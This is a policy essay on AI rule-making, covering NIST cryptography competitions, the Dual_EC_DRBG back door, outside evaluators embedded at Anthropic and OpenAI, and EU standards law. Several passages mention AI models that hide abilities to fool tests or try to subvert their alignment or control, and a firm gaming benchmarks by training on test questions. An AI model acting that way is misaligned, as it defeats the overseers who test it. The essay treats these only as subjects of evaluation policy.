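NIST repeated the method for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. It called for designs in December 2016, accepted 69 for the first round, and published three standards in August 2024. Public attacks eliminated some candidates very late in the process. In early 2022 a researcher broke one version of Rainbow, a signature scheme among the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. A committee voting in 2021 could easily have approved either scheme.

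A more recent example is HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST round for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* in July 2026. One researcher, working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

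The process caught the flaw before anyone had deployed HAWK. But the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and human experts had missed the flaw for two years. A government that runs such a competition today needs to give reviewers strong AI models, or a well-funded attacker may find a weakness that the public review missed. The companies that build those models therefore have part of the expertise needed to check rules in other fields too.

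Competitions can be slow. AES took almost five years from announcement to publication, and the quantum-resistant standards took seven years and eight months. Competitions also suit cryptography unusually well, because anyone can study a published design and a successful attack is easy to recognise.

Governments could use competitions to choose some AI test methods. A government could ask for tests that detect whether a model is hiding an ability, then pay other teams to train models that fool them. The test that the fewest teams could fool would win. This is harder than attacking a cipher, because the teams would need expensive models and a test that catches their models might still miss a stronger one. But the competition would at least replace some opinions about which test is best with evidence.

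### A standard with a possible back door

NIST's record also includes a serious failure. Programs need unpredictable numbers to create secret keys, and in 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating these numbers. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones.

The generator uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number s. Its random output is most of one coordinate of sQ, and a coordinate of sP becomes its next secret number.

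Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, and with it all later output, while the numbers still look random to everyone else. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

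Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility publicly in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard. In 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d, but the agency never convincingly explained how it chose the points.

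Outside reviewers had found the problem within about a year, so the failure was mainly in how NIST handled the warning. It relied too much on the NSA's expertise and had too little of its own. In 2014, an outside review panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA. The consensus process didn't prevent the problem either, since ISO had adopted the same generator. Some developers stopped trusting NIST's other elliptic curves, although nobody has found a similar weakness in them.

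The comparison with AES suggests that an author with an interest in the outcome can contribute safely if it must explain every choice and someone independent can reject the result. An AI company could similarly bias a standard by supplying test questions it had already trained its model on. A government might also want secrecy, because an intelligence agency that finds a weakness in a foreign AI system may prefer not to disclose it.

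### What governments already know about AI

Governments have expertise in some parts of AI measurement. NIST has tested face-recognition software for over two decades, using images the developers don't see. For a 2019 study, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million images and found that many made far more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. NIST could probably draft a sound rule on measuring false matches, because it has done the measurements itself.

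Public capacity for frontier AI is newer. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the AI Act, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also dealt with research funding and industrial policy. The Commission has chosen to rely on its own officials to check the standards for high-risk AI systems, instead of the outside consultants who usually check harmonised standards. It told the Ombudsman that the February 2025 review of the drafts had confirmed that its officials had the necessary expertise.

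The European Commission's observers in JTC 21 have shown this expertise only as critics, because they take no part in drafting. Five of the seven work in a unit that mainly handles regulation and compliance. A small group like this could commission test methods and judge them, as NIST does in its competitions.

The AI Office's one major advantage is legal power. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, access to the model for its own evaluation. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little experience of how well they work.

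The UK AI Security Institute has more technical capacity and less authority. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests leading models, sometimes before release, and Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, is used well beyond government. Shared software matters for rule-writing because two laboratories can compare their results only if they run a test the same way. But the institute depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

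The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also depends on agreements with AI companies. Its predecessor signed them with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Congress had allotted the predecessor up to $10 million for that year. CAISI can still do useful work at that scale. In 2025 its testers found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within a day.

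Testers who see only the finished model can find flaws in it, but they can't learn much about how the company trained it, what the company tested or which warnings it ignored. A rule on how companies should manage risk has to cover all three.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR the following month. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes'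 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's first main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research can make a safety rule's thresholds or tests outdated sooner than expected. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

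METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the public version would have had a more confident answer than Anthropic did.

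METR also made its own estimate, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

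The public could read this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for people who think AI is advancing too quickly. But outside scientists need much of that evidence to judge whether METR was right, and a rule-writer would need it to decide where to set a threshold.

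METR could at least disclose that redactions had happened and describe the important ones. It had weaker rights in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing at all. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had used only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to hide. Evaluators with deeper access get better evidence, but companies then have more reason to redact it.

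### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots, using the terms that Transluce published and those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

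| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control | How well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Effort | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months | A six-week pilot |
| Publication | The company could redact any non-public information | Public reports, including the limits of the work | The company can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

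The last restriction on Transluce is a serious problem for rule-writing. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the model's raw reasoning. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the public report can't include the result. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them for OpenAI. A government writing a rule for every company would not receive them under these terms.

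Transluce can publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This gives OpenAI some reason to grant access, since a long list of refusals would look bad. Lawmakers can also use the list to see which evidence they might need to obtain by law.

Access to people may matter as much as access to models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter someone who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work,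 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

The programme was already in dispute by early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Whoever is right about the agreement, OpenAI controls access, so Apollo can do little except complain in public.

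Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a broader version of this criticism. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of their employees. The point about authority seems the strongest, since a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority. The doubts about independence seem weaker, because social ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few qualified people, and METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment.

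A government could supply that authority without a large staff. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work. At that rate, a regulator that investigated ten such questions a year at each of five companies would need about 30 full-time investigators. The UK institute already has several times that many technical staff, though they have other work, and a regulator would have to compete with AI companies to hire qualified investigators.

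If the law let officials read what Anthropic redacted, they would usually have to keep trade secrets confidential. The public would then have to trust a threshold based on evidence it couldn't see, and NIST lost that kind of trust over Dual_EC_DRBG. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that scientists who don't profit from faster AI development can help set the standards. When a regulator has to withhold evidence, it could still publish the test method so others can look for flaws, list what it withheld, and let a second group of independent experts check the confidential part.

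## Which route gives a rule the better claim to bind people?

Public authorities have the better claim to decide how much risk people should bear, because they answer to courts and, at least indirectly, to voters. Consensus bodies have a good claim to decide how to measure that risk. Neither route is clearly more open to the people affected. Anyone can read the Commission's common specifications for free, but EU law gives outsiders fewer rights while the Commission drafts them than while a committee drafts a harmonised standard.

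Suppose a rule lets a face-recognition system make one false match in every 1,000 searches. The company that sells the system may have helped to choose that number, while a man whom the police arrest after a false match has probably never heard of the committee. Whether the rule can fairly bind them both depends on five things:

- legal authority: whether the author had a lawful power to write it;
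- participation: whether the people it affects could influence the text;
- openness: whether they can read it and find out who wrote it;
- reasons: whether the author explained the choices;
- review: whether a court can correct it.

### When a private standard becomes law

In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice took the view that a harmonised standard needs special justification even though it is voluntary. A Dublin builder had laid crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre. Pyrite in the rock swelled and cracked the building, and the builder spent more than €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the European standard for such rock, since a private body had written the standard.

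The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Commission requests the standard and publishes the reference that gives it legal effect. Under the ruling, the Commission must also subject the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring". The European Ombudsman quoted that phrase in a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

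The builder could still rely on ordinary Irish sales law, because the Court held that meeting the standard did not settle whether the rock was fit for sale under the Irish statute. By the same logic, the arrested man could probably still sue under data protection or liability law even if the system met a harmonised standard on accuracy.

If standards are law, people need to be able to read them, but the national standards bodies sell them. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court overturned the refusal, holding that free access to the law created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

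The ruling lets people request these texts from the Commission. It doesn't oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish them free, and the Court didn't decide whether copyright can protect them. (ISO and IEC, which sell many of the underlying texts, are contesting its consequences.)

The ruling also applies only late in the process. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so the ruling doesn't cover the drafts, minutes and experts' contributions that would show how the committee reached its decisions. On that view, anyone can now request EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI that the Commission cited in October 2026, but not the unfinished draft on bias.

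### May a private body hold this power?

An older ruling limits the powers an EU institution can hand over. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, collected levies from steelmakers to keep down the price of scrap metal. Bodies set up under Belgian private law calculated what each company owed. The Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged its bill, and the Court annulled it in *Meroni* (1958).

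The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it can check the results against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making policy, or exempt the other body from duties, such as giving reasons, that would have applied to the institution itself. The Court relaxed these limits somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling in emergencies. But that agency is a public body, and the law set detailed conditions for using the power.

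Delegating a test for nickel is easy to justify under *Meroni*, but delegating a limit on false matches by police systems is harder, because there is no objective criterion for how many wrongful arrests are acceptable.

Defenders of harmonised standards can reply that the EU hasn't delegated anything, since companies may ignore a standard and the Commission decides whether it gains legal effect. The Court has not settled this, and both arguments are weaker for AI. A biometric provider that ignores the standard must pay a notified body, so the standard isn't entirely voluntary. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal requirements. When the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, officials have little basis for checking the accuracy figure in a standard.

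In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for everyone else in the industry. In 2025 it upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates the fees that pay for rural telephone and internet service, because the company works under a federal agency that makes the final decision. US agencies keep similar control over consensus standards by adopting a particular edition, so a committee can't change the law by revising the standard.

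### Who sits on JTC 21

Participation is the most disputed test for AI standards, partly because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the membership for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched mainly on LinkedIn and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Whom they represent | People | Share |
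|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. The group saw no reason to expect bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants may advertise it to win clients, which would inflate their share. The count is also incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the number of registered experts above 200 but agreed that industry was still the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

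A year later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may describe much the same people. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independents, industry would have lost its majority in the campaign group's list. Outsiders can't check how the consultants described themselves, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so even a complete list of employers would not show whose interests they serve.

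A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because national delegations hold the votes and a multinational can join the standards body in each country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although they had to present positions that the national committees had agreed. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society.

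Consumer, environmental, union and small-business groups receive EU money to take part in standards work but have no vote. The four main groups together get about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only AI, according to European Commission figures. One of them, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group on risk and quality management.

That working group produced the best evidence that large companies don't always win. According to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the Commission judged the ISO standard unsuitable. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the group then agreed unanimously on a different text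 in October 2025. That text became EN 18286. A determined minority can prevail in the committee, at least when the Commission takes its side.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies.

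The European Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a good reason not to copy the whole rulebook, but it doesn't address the request for disclosure. The expert-group rules already let organisations openly represent an interest, and require the conflict declaration only from people who serve in a personal capacity.

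The Commission had a stronger argument for keeping drafts confidential. CEN and CENELEC's members earn money by selling standards, and releasing the preparatory documents could harm that business. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Confidentiality may also help rivals compromise, since an expert can drop an employer's preferred method without customers hearing about it. These reasons don't apply to a list of employers and clients, which would reveal nothing that CEN and CENELEC sell.

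The law on drafts remains unclear. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court took no position on whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. The standards also undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

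The finding supports the Commission's claim that it checks the standards properly. It is weaker evidence that JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies. Officials can also follow every rule in a system that gives some people too little influence.

### Government drafting under the same tests

A government has clearer legal authority than a consensus body, but results on the other tests are mixed. The table compares the two European documents with an ordinary rule from a US agency.

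| Test | Harmonised standard | Common specification | US agency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Commission request and citation | Power in an EU law, plus a member-state vote | Power from Congress |
| Participation | Interested parties draft; public enquiry | Consultation of an advisory forum | Anyone may comment on the proposal |
| Openness | Final text on request; working documents confidential | Final text free in the Official Journal | Proposal, main evidence and comments public |
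| Reasons | No general duty to explain choices publicly | Statement of reasons, often brief | Reply to significant objections |
| Court review | Mostly through the citation or a national case | EU or national courts, but hard for individuals to start | Open to most people whom the rule harms |

Even when a government publishes a rule for free, readers may also need a consensus standard that the rule refers to, as with the FDA's rule on electrode wires. In 2023, a US federal appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post such standards online for free because this was fair use.

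Drafting is the weakest part of the European government route. For common specifications, the AI Act requires the Commission to consult the advisory forum, but it sets no public comment period and doesn't require balance among the other people officials meet. The Commission did publish drafts of its medical device specifications and consult on them. Its general guidelines, known as the Better Regulation rules, also call for broad consultation, but it doesn't always follow them.

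In November 2025 the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) criticised how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not properly explained or documented why it skipped normal steps, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*.

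Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examined the sustainability case in *By invitation only*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. They describe a few closed-door consultations in which large companies and those with American interests were over-represented. They also warn that the Commission's planned new consultation rules would let a single Commissioner grant exemptions and would not require balance in targeted consultations. Many of the complaints about JTC 21 could therefore apply equally to a text that officials write in a hurry.

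Those cases concerned proposed laws, which Parliament and the member states could still amend. Parliament can't amend or veto a common specification, so mistakes made during drafting would be harder to correct.

The American notice-and-comment procedure gives outsiders more say. An agency publishes its proposal, accepts written comments from anyone and explains the final rule. Courts have strengthened each step. In *Portland Cement* (1973), an appeals court sent back emission limits for cement plants because the Environmental Protection Agency had not disclosed the test methods behind them in time. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected another agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars, because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

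The first ruling would be especially useful for AI. If a government based a limit on its own trials of face-recognition systems, companies and civil rights groups could check which photographs it used.

Honoring these rights takes time, but that explains only part of the nearly eight years OSHA needed for a workplace rule. The rights also don't give everyone equal influence, since a company can afford a long technical comment and the arrested man usually can't. The EU could adopt the parts that take the least time. The Commission could publish each draft specification with its test data, allow perhaps eight weeks for comments and answer the main objections, which would add months to a process that already takes years.

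### Which choices are technical?

The case for government drafting often rests on a distinction between technical choices and value choices. An example shows where the line falls.

Suppose the police run 10,000 face searches a year, and the person is in the database in 1,000 of them and missing from it in the other 9,000. Engineers test two settings.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
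| False matches among the 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 9 (0.1%) |
| Misses among the 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |

The strict setting prevents 81 false matches and causes 150 extra misses. It is the better choice if

81 × (harm of a false match) > 150 × (harm of a miss),

which means that a false match must do more than about 1.85 times as much harm as a miss. Engineers can establish the 81 and the 150. No test can show whether the true ratio of harms is above or below 1.85, because that depends on how people value an innocent person's freedom against catching a suspect.

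Some value choices look like details of measurement. Suppose the system makes false matches in 0.5% of searches for an ethnic group that accounts for a tenth of all searches, and in 0.1% of searches for everyone else. With an average of 0.14%, the system would pass a limit of 0.15% on the average but fail if the same limit applied to each group. Choosing between these limits decides whether a minority must accept five times everyone else's risk of a false match, even though a committee could present the choice as a question of statistics.

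EU law, for example, limits the tar and nicotine from cigarettes as measured by ISO methods, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. Many filters have tiny holes that dilute the smoke with air. The machine leaves these holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. Dutch health campaigners argued that some cigarettes on sale would exceed the limits under a more realistic test. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the law but held that ISO standards the EU had not published could not bind the general public.

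The AI Act makes such choices more common. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that harmonised standards will for the first time be used to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards covered matters such as whether a toy burns. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC asked how anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards". The European Ombudsman told the Commission that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

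The contrast with older standards is easy to exaggerate, because a limit on how fast a toy may burn also allows some injuries in return for cheaper toys. The main difference is that parents, toy makers and governments broadly agree about burns, while people disagree strongly about police surveillance and discrimination.

### Should only public authorities make value choices?

Some campaigners think governments have the better claim. Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations". *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a formal check on each new product law that relies on standards, to ensure that it doesn't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. It also recommends making these laws detailed enough to leave those bodies little discretion.

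The best argument for government-written rules is that the people who would bear the harm, such as those a system might misidentify, aren't on the committees where companies trade concessions with one another. Voters who dislike a government's limit can at least try to replace the government. Their control over the Commission is weak because they don't elect its members, but national ministers answer for the officials who vote on its specifications.

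One objection is that the two kinds of choice are hard to separate. If officials wrote only the limit, a committee could weaken it through its choice of test photographs. Officials would need enough expertise to notice, and the Commission has few people who have it. Public authorities also sometimes leave value choices out of their rules, as the FDA did with acceptable error rates for diabetic eye software.

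If neither the Commission nor a committee sets a limit, the company sets its own, without a vote, a public draft or a duty to publish its reasons. A committee's limit would be better on almost every test. Banning all value choices in standards could therefore leave people less protected if the government failed to set those limits itself.

The claim is more workable if committees may propose value choices but a public authority must decide them openly. JTC 21 could set out the options for face recognition, much as in the table of two settings, and describe who would gain and lose under each. The Commission would then choose one, publish its reasons and put the number in a common specification or other legal act. To do this, it would need the legal power to act before a standard had failed. The number would not need to change with every new model, because people's views on how many wrongful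 arrests are tolerable change much more slowly than test methods, which engineers may have to revise each year.

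## Do companies and trading partners accept specifications written by government?

European companies mostly accept common specifications as an emergency measure but oppose any wider use. Their most serious worry is that Europe will diverge from international standards, although this can also happen when consensus bodies write the standards. Under world trade rules, a government may write its own technical rules but is expected to start from a suitable international standard if one exists. A government text can gain wider acceptance when a consensus body adopts it, as ETSI did with a British code for connected devices.

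### Who objects, and why

By 2025, ten EU laws let the Commission write common specifications, according to *Common Specifications* (2025), a policy brief by Sweden's foreign trade agency, the National Board of Trade. In May 2025, the Commission proposed adding this power to sixteen more laws through Omnibus IV, a package to reduce paperwork for companies. Thirteen were directives on products such as lifts, radios and pressure equipment, and three were regulations on cableways, protective equipment and gas appliances.

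Industry associations from several sectors said in a *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* that the proposal would create a "parallel structure" beside the existing standards organisations. VDMA, which represents German machine makers, wants EU product law to keep relying mainly on harmonised standards, with common specifications only as a carefully governed exception. CEN, CENELEC, BusinessEurope (an employers' federation) and Orgalim (which represents technology manufacturers) have taken much the same position.

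Some of these critics have an obvious interest in the outcome, since the members of CEN and CENELEC sell standards and large companies would lose some of their influence in committees. But three small-business groups (SBS, SMEunited and the builders' federation EBC) also warned of fragmentation if the Commission used common specifications beyond "a strict last-resort basis", according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). KAN, a German body that brings together employers, unions and public authorities on workplace safety standards, has also been critical since October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

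The Commission replies that missing standards cost companies money too. The Swedish agency is wary of common specifications but agrees that companies without a standard often have to pay for outside assessments and get their products to market later. The industry associations don't really dispute this, and they cite the AI Act and the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment as cases where lawmakers set unrealistic starting dates.

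The two sides therefore agree on the problem but disagree about the remedy. Industry would rather speed up the standards or start the law later, while the Commission wants a fallback. A later start does companies little harm and benefits some of them. Most of the harm falls on the people the law is meant to protect, who have little say in industry's joint statements.

### Would the Commission lose the experts?

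The industry associations argue that the necessary expertise "is gathered in CEN, CENELEC and ETSI", and that nobody has properly investigated what it would cost the Commission and the member states to match it. This seems right for machinery or pressure equipment, because engineers who have spent decades on a product sit on the standards bodies' committees, and the Commission has nobody comparable.

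The argument is weaker for AI, because many JTC 21 experts had never written a standard before, and much of the relevant knowledge is in AI companies, universities and testing laboratories that have little to do with standards bodies. The Commission can also borrow experts, as it did for blood tests, though it would struggle to do this for many subjects at once. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit how many specifications the Commission writes, but not to rule them out.

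The industry associations add that common specifications wouldn't fix the main causes of delay, which they see as slow requests from the Commission and its checks before citing a standard. They report that, as of August 2022, the consultants who assess draft harmonised standards had approved only 19% of those they assessed. The checks may be too strict, in which case more and better-trained reviewers would help far more products than a few common specifications would. Or committees may often deliver texts that don't do what the law needs. The claim that committees hold the best expertise would then need qualifying, because they would lack expertise in writing for a legal purpose.

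The associations point to Articles 13 and 14 of the 2012 regulation as an alternative. These let the Commission identify information technology specifications from other bodies, such as the groups that write internet standards, for public authorities to refer to when they buy equipment. The Commission would get an expert text without drafting it. But those articles concern public purchasing and do not give products a presumption of conformity, so the law would have to change before the face-recognition company could benefit.

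### What world trade rules require

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory technical rules on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished. A government may depart from these standards if they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. Legitimate objectives include protecting health, safety and the environment, and preventing deception. The list isn't exhaustive, so protection against discrimination could probably count too.

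The agreement also gives governments a reason to follow international standards. If a rule pursues one of the listed objectives and matches the international standard, other countries must start by assuming that it doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily. If a rule could significantly affect trade and either differs from the international standard or has no such standard to follow, the government must notify the other members and consider their comments.

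Trading partners can challenge a government rule that isn't based on an international standard, as Peru did in a dispute over sardines. An EU regulation allowed only one European species to carry the name "sardines". Peru exported a related species, which an international food standard let sellers call "sardines" if they added the country, region or species. The EU argued that this would confuse its consumers. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU because it had not used the standard as a basis for its rule, and because a label such as "Pacific sardines" would have informed consumers well enough. Peru had to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate, so a country that challenges an EU rule must show more than that the rule differs from the standard.

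A provision on compulsory rules could still cover common specifications, even though they are voluntary on paper. In 2012 the Appellate Body treated American conditions for a "dolphin-safe" label as compulsory, even though companies could sell tuna without the label, because no one could claim that tuna was dolphin-safe without meeting them. The EU would have a better defence, since a manufacturer may depart from a common specification and still sell the same product with the same marking. But that defence wouldn't help much, because the agreement's code of practice for voluntary standards also requires their writers to start from international standards.

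The industry associations overstate the problem when they call common specifications "a serious technical barrier to trade". The WTO agreement on such barriers is mostly concerned with what a rule contains and how it affects trade, whoever wrote it. A common specification that followed an ISO standard would carry little risk of a trade dispute, while a harmonised standard that ignored one could still lead to a dispute. In AI, a consensus committee has already chosen to diverge from an international standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the ISO standard has more work to do in Europe. The EU can reasonably defend the choice, since the ISO standard's idea of risk doesn't fit the AI Act.

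For face recognition, the Commission could probably avoid most of the conflict. ISO and IEC already publish the 19795 series of standards for testing biometric systems. The Commission could use those test methods and add its own limit on false matches, because each country may choose its own level of protection under the trade agreement. A foreign company could then reuse its test results and would only have to check them against the European limit.

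Trading partners have already had a chance to object to the Commission's wider power to write specifications. The EU notified the Omnibus IV regulation to the WTO and received comments from China, including on the definition of a manufacturer's digital contact details, according to the European Union's *EU reply to comments from China* (2026). But this power restricts no trade until the Commission uses it, so the more important objections would come in response to an actual specification.

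### Why ISO and IEC held back their standards

European standards often copy international ones. CEN adopts ISO texts under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC adopts IEC texts under the Frankfurt Agreement. About a third of CEN's standards and three-quarters of CENELEC's are identical to international standards, so a company can often test a product once and sell it in Europe, Japan and Brazil.

ISO, IEC and their national members rely on income from selling standards. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that people could request standards cited in the Official Journal free of charge, so citation now threatened that income. By the time of the Swedish agency's 2025 brief, the standards organisations had not sent the Commission any standards containing ISO or IEC text for citation since the ruling, and ISO and IEC were in litigation with the Commission.

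Suppose ISO revised a safety standard for a machine in 2025. CEN could still publish the new version, and customers elsewhere might demand it, but in Europe only the old, cited version would give a presumption of conformity. The manufacturer would have to test against both versions or give up either the presumption or any customers who require the new one. Industry fears that common specifications will cause this kind of duplication, but here a dispute about copyright and money caused it, although the Commission had written no specification.

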